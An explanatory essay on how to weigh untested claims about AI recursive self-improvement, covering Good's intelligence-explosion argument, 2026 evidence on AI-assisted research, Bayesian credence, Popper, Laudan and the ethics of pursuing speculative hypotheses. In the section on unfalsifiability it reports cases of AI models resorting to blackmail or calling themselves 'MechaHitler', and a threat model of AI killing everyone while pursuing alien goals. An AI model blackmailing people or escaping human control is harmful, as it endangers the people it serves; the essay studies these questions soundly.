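# How to judge untested claims about AI self-improvement when experts disagree

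## The claim that AI will improve itself, and the reactions to it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next ones. The idea is nearly as old as AI research, and for half a century it remained theoretical. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar where the futurists talked freely about an "intelligence explosion" while academics like him avoided such speculation. By the time Conitzer published *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), start-ups existed solely to bring the process about, and the largest AI developers were discussing it publicly.

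Some AI experts expect machines far beyond human ability within a few years, while others regard the prospect as fantasy or salesmanship. Outsiders have to decide what to believe before the claim can be decisively tested, because the decisive test would be whether such machines arrive.

### Good's argument

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper opens by asserting that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument it is remembered for takes up only a few lines and runs as follows.

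1. Suppose that a machine exists which far surpasses every human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Good called such a machine ultraintelligent.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore "design even better machines".
4. A better machine is also a better designer, so the step repeats.
5. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

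Good did not spell out the fourth step, but the philosopher Toby Ord does in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that the argument needs the first system to create a second, the second a third, and so on, with each one better than the last at AI research in particular.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some popular quotations leave out this condition, but Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, kept it when he quoted the passage. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

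In his argument, Good did not say how much better each machine would be than its predecessor or how long each would take to design the next, and the outcome depends on both. Suppose the first machine takes a year to produce its successor. If every later generation also takes a year, ten generations take ten years. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits within two years. Ord shows that growth can become unlimited in a finite time only if the time between generations, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time can shrink no further. So someone can accept that machines will design better machines and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

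### Three claims under one name

In October 2026 Conitzer attended a meeting organised by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. His working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, but its members soon noticed that they meant different things by the phrase. If it covers cases where people still carry out some of the steps and AI only speeds up the rest, Conitzer thinks the process has already begun. Ord deliberately uses the term in the widest sense, from cases where humans do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it, and he includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Two people can therefore agree that recursive self-improvement is under way but have very different futures in mind, so it helps to split the claim into a weak, a middle and a strong form.

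The weak form, the assistance claim, is that AI does a substantial share of the work of AI research. Simple counts provide evidence about it, such as the share of code that AI writes or the number of experiments it runs unattended. Ord cites the use of AI to find better methods of training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way of multiplying matrices in 2022. In a small test, Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train from scratch as large a language model as it could with the available computing resources. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that trained it. Conitzer takes the result to show that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, which supports the assistance claim, but not that it can find the new ideas that a better successor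 might require.

The stronger acceleration claim is that this work makes AI progress measurably faster than it would otherwise be. This is difficult to test because it requires comparing the actual rate of progress with the rate people would have achieved without AI's help, and ruling out other causes of a speed-up, such as faster growth in computing power. Counts of output are not enough on their own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the increase in code does not mean an equal increase in research (Kwa 2026). Using standard economic assumptions, and supposing that the code is as good and as concise as before, he infers that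 coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He adds that some of his colleagues disagree. Even a correct estimate of researchers' output would not measure the rate of AI progress, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for the computers that run the experiments.

Good's own claim, the explosion claim, is the strongest of the three. It holds that the loop sustains itself and speeds up until AI far exceeds human ability within a short time. One measured speed-up cannot establish this, since AI might double the pace of research once and never raise it again. The relevant evidence is a series of observations showing whether each generation of AI makes the next gain larger or quicker, or whether the gains shrink. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that people would recognise the decisive moment if they lived through it. In remarks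 published in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing.

In late 2026 the three claims have quite different levels of support. Companies and journalists widely report assistance. Anthropic's own figure from May 2026 is that Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code, and even the sceptical Salvaggio (2026) repeats it in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Acceleration has its first outside measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The explosion claim remains undecided. Cotra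 (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation of the speed-up implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year, but only "if acceleration compounds". Conitzer sees little direct evidence that an AI system could create a significantly more capable successor on its own.

### What people said about it in 2026

Public statements about AI self-improvement often use the word "singularity", which usually means the moment when AI improves itself too fast for people to keep up. In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a quantity becomes infinite.

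In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". That summer Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world had reached the singularity. The Week reported both statements and contrasted them with the view of Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, that talk of the singularity and of conscious AI was speculative and "made up".

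Huang spoke at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September 2026, the date given in Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*. According to 龙 (2026), in *黄仁勋发声*, he called a forecast of human extinction made up, but described self-improvement as a combination of reasonable engineering ideas that a company can test and control like any other product. These ideas include reinforcement learning and the use of AI to generate training data. He therefore accepts a loop of improvement but denies that it will run out of control.

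The scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, complained that none of the executives who announced the singularity had defined it. If there ever is such a moment, he wrote, "it's not one that's going to happen in this decade."

By November the argument had turned explicitly to self-improvement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written in an essay that he expected superintelligence by 2030. He replied to his critics on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), calling this "a wild claim" and defending it by arguing that AI research offers plenty of measurable targets for an AI system to work towards. A week earlier Salvaggio had compared a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where each pass adds noise until only noise is left. Surveys and interviews of AI researchers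 show a similar spread of opinion.

### Credence and the odds form of Bayes' rule

Most of these speakers state their view as a plain yes or no, but a claim that nobody can check yet calls for degrees of confidence. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to its being true, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Bayes' rule specifies how a credence should change with new evidence, and it is easiest to apply to credences written as odds.

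Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20 per cent is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

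With H for the claim and E for the evidence, the same rule reads

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

It follows from the more familiar form of Bayes' theorem, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Dividing this equation for H by the same equation for not-H cancels P(E), so we don't need to know how probable the evidence was overall, only how much better one hypothesis predicts it than the other.

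Suppose a woman wonders whether her neighbours have gone on holiday. It is holiday season, so she starts with a credence of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Then she sees several days' post sticking out of their letterbox. She judges the probability of this to be 60 per cent if they are away and 5 per cent if they are at home, so the likelihood ratio is 12. Multiplying the odds by 12 gives 3 to 1, and her credence rises to 75 per cent. In the evening a light goes on in the house. She judges the probability of this to be 30 per cent if they are away, since they might own a timer, and 90 per cent if they are at home. The likelihood ratio is one third, so the odds fall to 1 to 1 and her credence falls to 50 per cent.

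The piled-up post was strong evidence because post seldom piles up when people are at home. If it piled up just as often when they were home as when they were away, the ratio would be 1 and seeing it should not change her estimate, however striking it looked. A second observer's report about the same letterbox should not change her estimate either, since she already knows what is in it. She may multiply by a further ratio only for what new evidence adds to the old. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 50 per cent and saw the same post would have ended at odds of 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent.

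Evidence can't change a starting credence of exactly zero, because zero times any ratio is still zero. According to Gizmodo, Good, a Bayesian statistician, gave a small positive probability to the existence of God so that new data could in principle change his mind.

The rule also helps distinguish the three forms of the self-improvement claim. An explosion requires acceleration, and acceleration requires assistance, so it is inconsistent to consider the explosion claim more probable than the acceleration claim. Evidence that nearly settles the weakest claim, assistance, may barely change the probability of the strongest, explosion. Suppose someone gives the explosion claim a probability of 10 per cent, then learns that AI writes most of the code at a leading company. They think this would be 90 per cent probable if an explosion were coming and 75 per cent probable if not, since a good coding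 tool can exist without one. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so their credence in the explosion claim rises to just under 12 per cent.

Those figures are invented, and the disagreement is largely about what the real ones should be. A reader outside the field cannot run the experiment that would supply them, and there is no expert consensus to rely on. If no observation can yet refute the explosion claim, does it make sense to assign it a probability at all? Is an argument of a few lines from 1965 worth checking, and at which step is it most likely to fail? Which facts, measurable now, would be much more likely if an explosion were coming than if the gains were going to run out? How accurate have similar forecasts been? And how much should a reader's estimate change when a prominent engineer calls the idea nonsense, when the experts split, or when the people who believe it look like cranks?

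## What it means to say that a claim cannot be tested

The word "untestable" can describe at least four situations, and only one of them is a fault in the claim itself. This matters for the explosion claim, since some people say nobody can test it and so decline to give it any probability.

- No possible observation could count against the claim. A horoscope that promises an important change, which the reader may or may not notice, fits any week the reader could have.
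- No observation can count against it yet, because people lack the means to make one. Nobody could check a claim about the far side of the Moon until 1959, when a spacecraft first photographed it.
- Only the event itself would settle it. If a geologist says that a certain volcano will erupt this century, tremors can make an eruption more or less probable, but only an eruption or the end of the century decides the matter.
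- The evidence exists, but outsiders cannot see it. A private company's claim to be profitable is like this until the company opens its books.

Only the horoscope makes no factual claim. The claims about the Moon, the volcano and the company's profits concern ordinary matters of fact, and a person can reasonably judge how likely each is to be true before the answer is known.

The only possible obstacle to testing the claim that AI assists with research is that some of the evidence is hidden. Anyone can give an AI system a research task and watch what it does, as Conitzer did. But outsiders cannot check a company's figure for the share of its code that AI writes, because they cannot repeat the company's count.

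A few companies also hold most of the records relevant to the acceleration claim. Even if they released them, the records would not show how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. A company could approximate that rate by withholding AI tools from some of its teams for a few months. So part of this claim is untested because no one has run an experiment that people already know how to run.

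How testable the explosion claim is depends on its wording. No number of years without an intelligence explosion can disprove "There will be an intelligence explosion one day", but "There will be one by 2040" will be proved false if none has happened by the end of 2040. Until then, only an explosion could settle it. The phrases "far exceeds human ability" and "within a short time" also need numbers, or a defender can always say that the gap was not yet wide enough or the time not yet up. Sceptics need to be just as specific. Marcus's forecast that no singularity will happen in this decade has a date, which makes it easier to check than Huang's remark that the whole idea is made up.

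### Popper and the white swans

People who demand that claims be testable usually cite the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was struck as a young man by the difference between Einstein's theory of relativity and the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which the older physics made very improbable. If Eddington's observations of 1919 had shown no bending, they would have refuted the theory. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would have refuted psychoanalysis. He concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, which means that some possible observation would rule it out. He thought Marxism had begun with real predictions, but that when they failed, its followers added assumptions until the theory fitted the facts again.

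The criterion rests on a point of logic, usually illustrated with swans. A million white swans do not prove that all swans are white, since the next one may be black, but a single black swan refutes it. Conversely, one black swan proves the statement "at least one swan is not white", but no finite search refutes it, because there may be a black swan where no one has looked.

The claim that an intelligence explosion will happen, with no date given, has the same logical form as "at least one swan is not white". The claim that one will never happen has the same form as "all swans are white". By Popper's criterion, a hypothesis is scientific only if an observation could refute it, so strictly the sceptic's claim is scientific and the believer's is not. That difference comes from the logical form of the claims rather than from evidence about AI, so it does not show which claim is true.

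Popper used the criterion more carefully than many who cite it. He held that in practice one contrary observation is never enough to reject a theory, because the observation may be faulty. He also granted that unscientific theories can be enlightening.

### Laudan's case against any such criterion

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan (1983) argued that neither Popper's criterion of falsifiability nor any other known criterion separates science from non-science. He thought a useful criterion must give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, because we need necessary conditions to show that astrology is not a science and sufficient conditions to show that physics is one.

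Laudan argues that falsifiability is a poor criterion for what counts as science. It leaves in doubt the standing of well-supported statements that something exists, such as the statement that there are atoms. It also admits any crackpot theory, such as the flat Earth theory, if its believers will name an observation that would change their minds. Laudan also rejects the idea that being well tested is what makes a claim scientific. Carpenters have excellent evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, yet nobody calls carpentry a science, while cosmology counts as a science even though parts of it are highly speculative.

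Larry Laudan's most useful point for anyone trying to set a credence is that testability "entails nothing whatever about belief-worthiness". A testable statement excludes certain observations, and whether it deserves belief depends on what people found when they looked. He proposed dropping the words "unscientific" and "pseudo-science" and asking directly how well founded a claim is.

Some philosophers disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, work on the problem waned after Laudan's paper and then revived. In 2013 Pigliucci and Mahner argued that one can clarify the concept without necessary and sufficient conditions, and Hansson defended a definition that has such conditions, provided that each discipline adds its own criteria. A reader who wants to know how probable an intelligence explosion is doesn't need a line between science and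 pseudoscience, though school authorities need one to decide what belongs in a biology lesson.

Laudan separates testability from belief a little too sharply. If every possible observation is equally probable whether a claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and no observation can make anyone more confident in the claim. The claim may still be true, but anyone who is very sure of it must have been sure before seeing any evidence.

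### Whether the subject is scientific

In October 2013 David Sumpter, who builds mathematical models of collective behaviour, wrote a guest post for the blog of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Sumpter called talk of an intelligence explosion "nonsense" and placed it outside serious scientific discussion. He wrote that scientists make models, test the predictions against data and revise the models. The next day, in *No nonsense*, Häggström (2013) accepted that description but denied that it excludes the subject from science. He said he was agnostic about whether an explosion is likely and defended only the subject's scientific standing, in roughly these steps.

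1. Take the hypothesis that an intelligence explosion is likely to happen around 2100. Nobody can test it directly today.
2. Nobody can directly test today what climate scientists say about the distant future either.
3. Climate scientists derive their claims, by way of models, from things that people can test now, such as the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the feedback from water vapour.
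4. Science admits deduction as well as observation, so a conclusion reached in this way is scientific.
5. A hypothesis about an intelligence explosion can rest on testable parts in the same way, and then it is scientific too.

He adds a deliberately extreme example. Nobody has put a newborn child into a tank of fuming nitric acid for half an hour, yet the evidence that the child would die is overwhelming, because it follows from well-tested chemistry and physiology. He lists the growth of computing power, the fact that nature has produced intelligent life at least once, and research on human biases as testable parts of the explosion hypothesis. He concedes that the climate hypothesis is incomparably better supported.

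Sumpter responded to this concession by arguing that climate science is better developed because it has more data, and that more hours of thought would not have made up for a lack of data. He said he could invent any number of plausible models of future AI, some predicting an explosion and others not, but each would include many quantities he could not estimate. He recommended comparing how much space Darwin's *Origin of Species* and the essays Häggström cited give to data and to theory. Häggström answered that no data conclusively show an explosion to be possible and likely, which is why he called the question open, but that there are data that can inform a model, and he had just listed some. Sumpter said he had meant data of the informative kind, and that there was far too little of it to support so much theory. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how long a chain of reasoning a given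 amount of data can support. Häggström was willing to accept a longer one because the future of humanity might be at stake.

Häggström is right that an untested conclusion can be scientific, and even close to certain. But Sumpter's objection still applies to how well the conclusion is supported, since a deduction gives its conclusion no more support than its premises have together. In the nitric acid case, people have measured every link. In the explosion case, at least one link was missing, and Häggström named it himself. He called it the "return on cognitive investment", which is roughly how much further ability a system gets back from the ability it spends on improving itself. Growth in computing power is little evidence of how large that return is. The high stakes are a reason to investigate it, but they don't supply the missing evidence.

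### Vulgopopperianism

Sumpter at least asked for evidence. In 2017 Häggström described a way of using Popper that makes evidence unnecessary, which he called vulgopopperianism. A vulgopopperian knows Popper's philosophy moderately well and is fond of the swan example. Whenever two hypotheses compete, he uses some asymmetry between them to put the whole burden of proof on the one he dislikes. He then takes the other for granted until the one he dislikes is conclusively proved.

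The occasion was a seminar in Gothenburg, at which Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi attacked Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a related article, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) complained that the people who warn of serious dangers from AI tacitly rely on the idea of a singularity, which they trace to Good. The dispute at the seminar was narrower than that. All three men accepted that machines far more intelligent than people are possible in principle, and they disagreed about whether human technology could produce them within a century or so. Häggström set out the alternatives as two hypotheses:

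- H1: superintelligence is hard, and technological progress will not reach it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy, and progress can reach it by 2100 if nobody hampers it.

Häggström says his opponents, Lappin and Dubhashi, treated H1 like the statement that all swans are white, which stands until somebody finds a counterexample. For H1, the counterexample would be a superintelligent machine. He says they set aside the evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility". For example, Ray Kurzweil had proposed scanning a human brain and copying its computational structure onto faster hardware. Lappin and Dubhashi mentioned one potential complication and considered the proposal no further.

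Häggström then imagines a vulgopopperian who favors H2 instead. This man argues that if H2 is false, there must be some obstacle that one can state and prove, such as a theorem that the only way to find the design of a superintelligent machine is blind search through an astronomically large number of candidates. Nobody has shown such an obstacle, so he concludes that H2 stands and that H1 is a mere logical possibility. Häggström uses this argument only to show that the same trick works for either side, and he recommends treating the two hypotheses symmetrically at the start.

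The trick also misuses Popper. He allowed people to retain a theory provisionally once it had withstood rigorous testing, not merely because it had the grammatical form of "all swans are white". H1 and H2 also do not fit the swan pattern neatly. If governments restrict AI research and superintelligence has not arrived by 2100, a defender of H2 can say that somebody hampered progress. If superintelligence does arrive, a defender of H1 can call it extreme luck.

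Häggström's own position has a weakness. Dubhashi had written that arguments about continually self-improving AI show ignorance of the current state of AI. Häggström answered that such arguments concern what might happen after a breakthrough, possibly in the distant future. In the discussion that followed, a reader pointed out that recent progress in AI would then be irrelevant too. The reader was right. Someone who dismisses the failures of present systems because the argument concerns later ones cannot cite the successes of present systems as support without explaining how they are relevant to the later ones.

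### When one side should carry more of the burden

Asking both sides for equal evidence is a sensible starting point, but sometimes there are good reasons to ask one side for more. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine needs far more evidence than someone who doubts him, because the law of conservation of energy has passed countless tests, which makes his claim very unlikely from the start. To demand as much from their opponents, Lappin and Dubhashi would have needed an equally well-tested reason why nobody can build superintelligence by 2100. They could not appeal to a law of nature that forbids it altogether, because they had agreed that it is possible in principle.

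A thorough search that finds nothing also shifts the burden of proof. If ten people have walked around a small pond in Sweden and seen only white swans, anyone who says there is a black one on it needs to explain how they all missed it. How much an empty search counts depends on how likely it was to find the thing if it was there, so this search is almost no evidence about whether there are black swans in Australia.

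Testing a claim also depends on access to the evidence. If a company says its AI has doubled the speed of its research, the company holds the records needed to check this, and doubters can only ask for them. It is fair to expect the company to show the records or let an outside body inspect them, and to give the figure less credence while the company refuses.

Cases where one mistake would be worse than the other are trickier. Regulators make a drug company show that a new medicine is safe before selling it because they think approving a harmful drug is worse than delaying a good one. That rule governs whether the drug may be sold, and it does not imply that an untested drug is probably harmful. People who worry about an intelligence explosion sometimes argue that developers should likewise have to prove safety first. They may be right, but their argument does not change how probable an explosion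 is. Similarly, a funding body can require data before it pays for research without implying that the claim being studied is improbable. When Sumpter told Häggström that the onus was on him to provide the data, Häggström could reply "Fair enough" without conceding that an explosion was improbable.

### The charge that the arguments are unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (November 2025) made a sharper version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems built with anything like present methods will have alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The critics published their essay on the website of Mechanize and open it by remarking that their opponents expect the critics' work to destroy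 the world, so they are a party to the dispute.

Their standard is reasonable. They ask that a theory about future systems also make testable predictions about earlier ones, and they call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not ask for an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. They also make a complaint close to Popper's about the Marxists, that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how language models would develop and then declared each development compatible with what the two had always said.

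Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence of alien drives, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human vices, so the list fits a theory of human-like drives better. They may be right, but if the list counts against the theory of alien drives, that theory can be tested and it is wrong to call it unfalsifiable. Laudan noticed the same habit in older disputes, where people called a rival view untestable when it could be tested and, more often than not, had already failed. The two accusations need different answers, because a vague theory needs more precise wording, whereas a failed one needs replacing.

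The essay is about what advanced AI would want, but its standard also applies to claims about self-improvement. Good's argument in its bare form doesn't meet that standard, because it contains no prediction about machines less capable than his ultraintelligent one. A version with figures for how much each generation of AI should speed up work on the next would meet it, because people could compare those figures with present systems.

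El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, disputed the explosion claim directly. Writing at the end of November 2025, the Tunisian management scholar counted "exactly zero instances" of what Good had described sixty years earlier. He wrote that no system had improved itself in an open-ended way without human help. Experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers had made every major advance in the design of AI models since 2023. He added that annual spending on research and development grew from 52 billion dollars in 2020 to a projected 250 billion in 2025, while the yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He concluded that the record refutes the mechanism behind the explosion.

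The figures don't support that conclusion, because MMLU scores stop at 100 per cent and a model that already answers nine questions in ten correctly cannot gain another sixteen points. The sixty years are weak evidence for a different reason. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would follow once a machine could outdo people at designing machines. No such machine existed in those years, so both those who accepted his argument and those who rejected it should have expected no explosion, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. The record does count against believers who gave early dates, including Good, whose forecast for the twentieth century was testable and failed.

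El Louadi's better argument is that people still choose the goals, data and search methods whenever a model helps improve itself. This is a theory about why models do not improve themselves without people, and it could be right. Later events can test it, and his evidence for it stops in 2025.

Yudkowsky had already written a general reply to arguments from an uneventful past in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). He imagined a spokesman for an investment fund who points out that every investor who withdrew money after two years received 144 per cent of it. The spokesman says that expecting the same next time is pure observation, while suspecting fraud is mere theory. His opponent answers that nobody has observed the rule that connects past payments to future ones. An honest fund and a pyramid scheme would both have paid the early investors, so the payments alone are not enough to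 distinguish them. "It has not happened yet, so it will not happen" likewise depends on a theory about why it has not happened, and anyone who makes the argument has to defend that theory.

The spokesman also boasts that his forecast is falsifiable, whereas his opponent can only say that the fund may or may not collapse within two years. Yudkowsky responds with the example of a coin. A single toss can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads, but not the claim that it is fair. Nobody would conclude from this that coins found in the street always land heads. To extend his example, ten heads in a row would be 1,024 times as probable if the coin always landed heads as if it were fair, so someone who thought it was fair would have to change their mind, even though nothing had strictly falsified that view. Evidence can also gradually change the probability of an intelligence explosion long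 before anything settles the question.

The reply does not work equally well against every argument. One reader commented under the essay that he could find nobody who seriously argued like the spokesman. When another offered *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* as an example, the first answered that Barnett and colleagues do engage with their opponents' theory and claim that the evidence fits a rival theory better. He was right, and pointing to hidden causes does not answer them. The reply works better against the argument from sixty quiet years, and it also applies to believers. Anyone who extends the recent speed-up of AI research until it reaches superintelligence is assuming that the causes of the speed-up will persist and compound, which nobody has observed either. When Häggström offered the growth of computing power as data in 2013, a commenter objected in much the same way that world population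 once grew exponentially too, and nobody expects it to do so forever.

The objection that there is currently no evidence is wrong about assistance. It was fair about acceleration until outsiders began to measure it in 2026. It is correct about an explosion, but it should lower a reader's credence only slightly, because both sides expected to see no evidence of one by now. The objection that a claim is unfalsifiable does not apply to assistance or acceleration. It applies to the explosion claim when believers give neither a date nor a size, and they can answer it by supplying both.

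## When an untested argument deserves serious attention

Scientists regularly spend years on ideas they think are probably wrong. Philosophers of science call this pursuit, which means working on a hypothesis to learn more about it, and distinguish it from acceptance, which means treating the hypothesis as true. Someone who gives the explosion claim a credence of 2 per cent should not accept it, but may still have good reason to pursue it or to pay someone else to.

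### Pursuit and acceptance

Larry Laudan drew this distinction in 1977. In what he called the context of acceptance, scientists choose which theory to treat "as if it were true", for example when deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. In the context of pursuit, they choose what to work on, and Laudan noticed that they often choose theories that are "patently less acceptable" than their rivals. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, explains the problem this distinction solves. A new theory starts with almost no support and gains it only if people develop and test it. If scientists could work only on well-supported theories, no new theory would ever gain support or challenge the established ones.

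Pursuing a theory includes stating it precisely, drawing out its consequences and testing them, but not believing it or even thinking it probable. Duerr and Fischer (2025) adopt this definition from the philosopher Peter Achinstein in *Rationally warranted promise*. The nineteenth-century chemist Berzelius, for example, did extensive work on atomic weights, which were part of Dalton's atomic theory. He also publicised the theory's problems, because he wanted "to lay open all the difficulties of that hypothesis". Nyrup (2017), who describes this case in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, adds that some other chemists used the theory while denying that they accepted it as true.

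The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that work on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. He thought such work made sense only as part of a division of labour, with other people working on the more likely theory. Nyrup answers that a reliable test of a false theory shows that it is false, which is itself a truth. There may also be much more left to learn from an untested theory than from an established one.

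Laudan advised pursuing whichever line of research is currently solving problems fastest. Nyrup agrees with earlier critics that this relies only on past results, when what matters is what further work would produce. Laudan's advice would have given nobody a reason to investigate Good's argument in 1965, because the argument, like any new idea, had not yet solved any problems.

### Peirce's economy of research

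Even if an idea doesn't need prior support, researchers still have to choose which ideas to pursue, because nobody can work on everything. The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote that he received about fifty new papers a week and could not have given them all a fair hearing even if he had done nothing else. The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce had made the same point in a 1903 lecture manuscript, transcribed on FromThePage. He wrote that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while testing each one takes a great deal of time, energy and money. He thought researchers should compare those demands with what they could learn from the hypothesis.

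Peirce had already put this idea into mathematical form in an 1879 note, *Economy of Research*. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) suggests that the note may be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. It gives a rule for dividing effort between questions. A researcher starts with the most rewarding question and works on it alone until the easy discoveries run out and the return on further work falls to that of the next best question. The researcher then divides effort between the two, keeping their returns equal, until those returns fall to that of a third. By this rule, a neglected subject can deserve its first few months of work even if it doesn't justify a large institute.

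Peirce also liked hypotheses that are quick to eliminate. Nyrup recounts that Peirce compared research to twenty questions, in which a good question narrows the possibilities whatever the answer. Peirce even thought that the improbability of a hypothesis could sometimes be a reason to test it early, if a test would quickly rule it out.

### Nyrup's model

Nyrup turned Peirce's idea into a calculation. For a researcher who has so far suspended judgement about a hypothesis h, it reads

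expected gain = P(h) × [G(accept, true) × P(accept | h) + G(reject, true) × P(reject | h)] + P(not-h) × [G(accept, false) × P(accept | not-h) + G(reject, false) × P(reject | not-h)]

P(h) is the researcher's credence before the work begins. P(accept | h) is the probability that the work will produce enough evidence to accept h if h is true, and the other three conditional probabilities work the same way. Together, these four probabilities describe how good the available tests are. Each G is the change in the value of what the researcher knows, compared with still suspending judgement. It is positive for accepting a truth or rejecting a falsehood, and negative for accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth. Inconclusive work adds nothing because the researcher is still suspending judgement.

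Credence is only one of the nine quantities in the formula, and a lower credence can raise the total. Suppose a test never misleads, confirms h 30 per cent of the time when h is true, and refutes it 90 per cent of the time when h is false, and that either result is worth 1. At a credence of 50 per cent, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. At a credence of 2 per cent, it is 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The less probable hypothesis is the better one to test because the test is more likely to settle the question. This example overstates the value of testing improbable hypotheses, though, since few people would value refuting a 2 per cent hypothesis as highly as confirming it. If the credence is exactly 0 or 1, the researcher has nothing to learn from the test.

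Nyrup left the cost of research out of the formula because it is unclear how to weigh money against knowledge. He suggests treating it as a budget and choosing the set of hypotheses that promises the most knowledge within it. A cheap enough test can then be worthwhile even when almost nobody expects it to succeed. In the 1980s physicists looked for a "fifth force", about 1 per cent as strong as gravity and with a range of around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded the idea as refuted, but some kept running the experiments because the apparatus was already in place and could also reveal other departures from Newton's law of gravitation.

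The formula measures only gains in knowledge. Nyrup treats moral and political goals separately, but they matter a great deal for AI self-improvement. People can pursue the explosion claim by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, or by trying to build a system that improves itself without help. Either would teach them something, but building such a system could also cause the explosion many of them fear. Fischer counts moral hazards against an experiment, and here they could far outweigh the money spent on computers and salaries.

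### When speculation is legitimate

In *Speculation: Within and About Science*, Achinstein asks when scientists may propose a hypothesis without evidence for it, and he rejects three answers. Newton claimed to frame no hypotheses, but he did not keep to that himself. Whewell and Popper allowed speculation as long as people test it, but did not say when. Feyerabend, as Achinstein reads him, set no limits. Achinstein thinks the standards depend on the aims and knowledge of the people who speculate and of those who judge them. Schindler fairly objects in his review, *Speculation*, that Achinstein never spells these standards out.

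Achinstein's earlier proposal, from 1993, is more definite. As Nyrup reports it, a theory is reasonable for a scientist to pursue if the scientist has good reason to ask certain questions, to set certain requirements for the answers, and to believe that the theory supplies answers that meet them. Achinstein was thinking of Niels Bohr, whose 1913 model of the atom broke with accepted physics. Bohr did not claim that the model was correct or even probable, but he argued that other physicists should test and develop it.

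Achinstein defines a speculation as a hypothesis for which a person knows of no evidence, so the label depends on what counts as evidence. On the usual Bayesian view, evidence is anything that raises the probability of the hypothesis. METR's measurement of the speed-up at Anthropic slightly raises the probability of the explosion claim, so the claim is no longer a speculation for anyone who knows of the measurement. Achinstein himself sets a stricter standard, which requires the evidence to make it more probable than not that an explanation connects it with the hypothesis. By that standard, the explosion claim is still a speculation. In the review *Speculation* (2019), Haufe objects that Achinstein's term covers deliberate fictions, such as the imaginary fluid that Maxwell used in 1855 to work out the mathematics of magnetic fields. Good's machine was not a deliberate fiction, since he expected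 somebody to build it.
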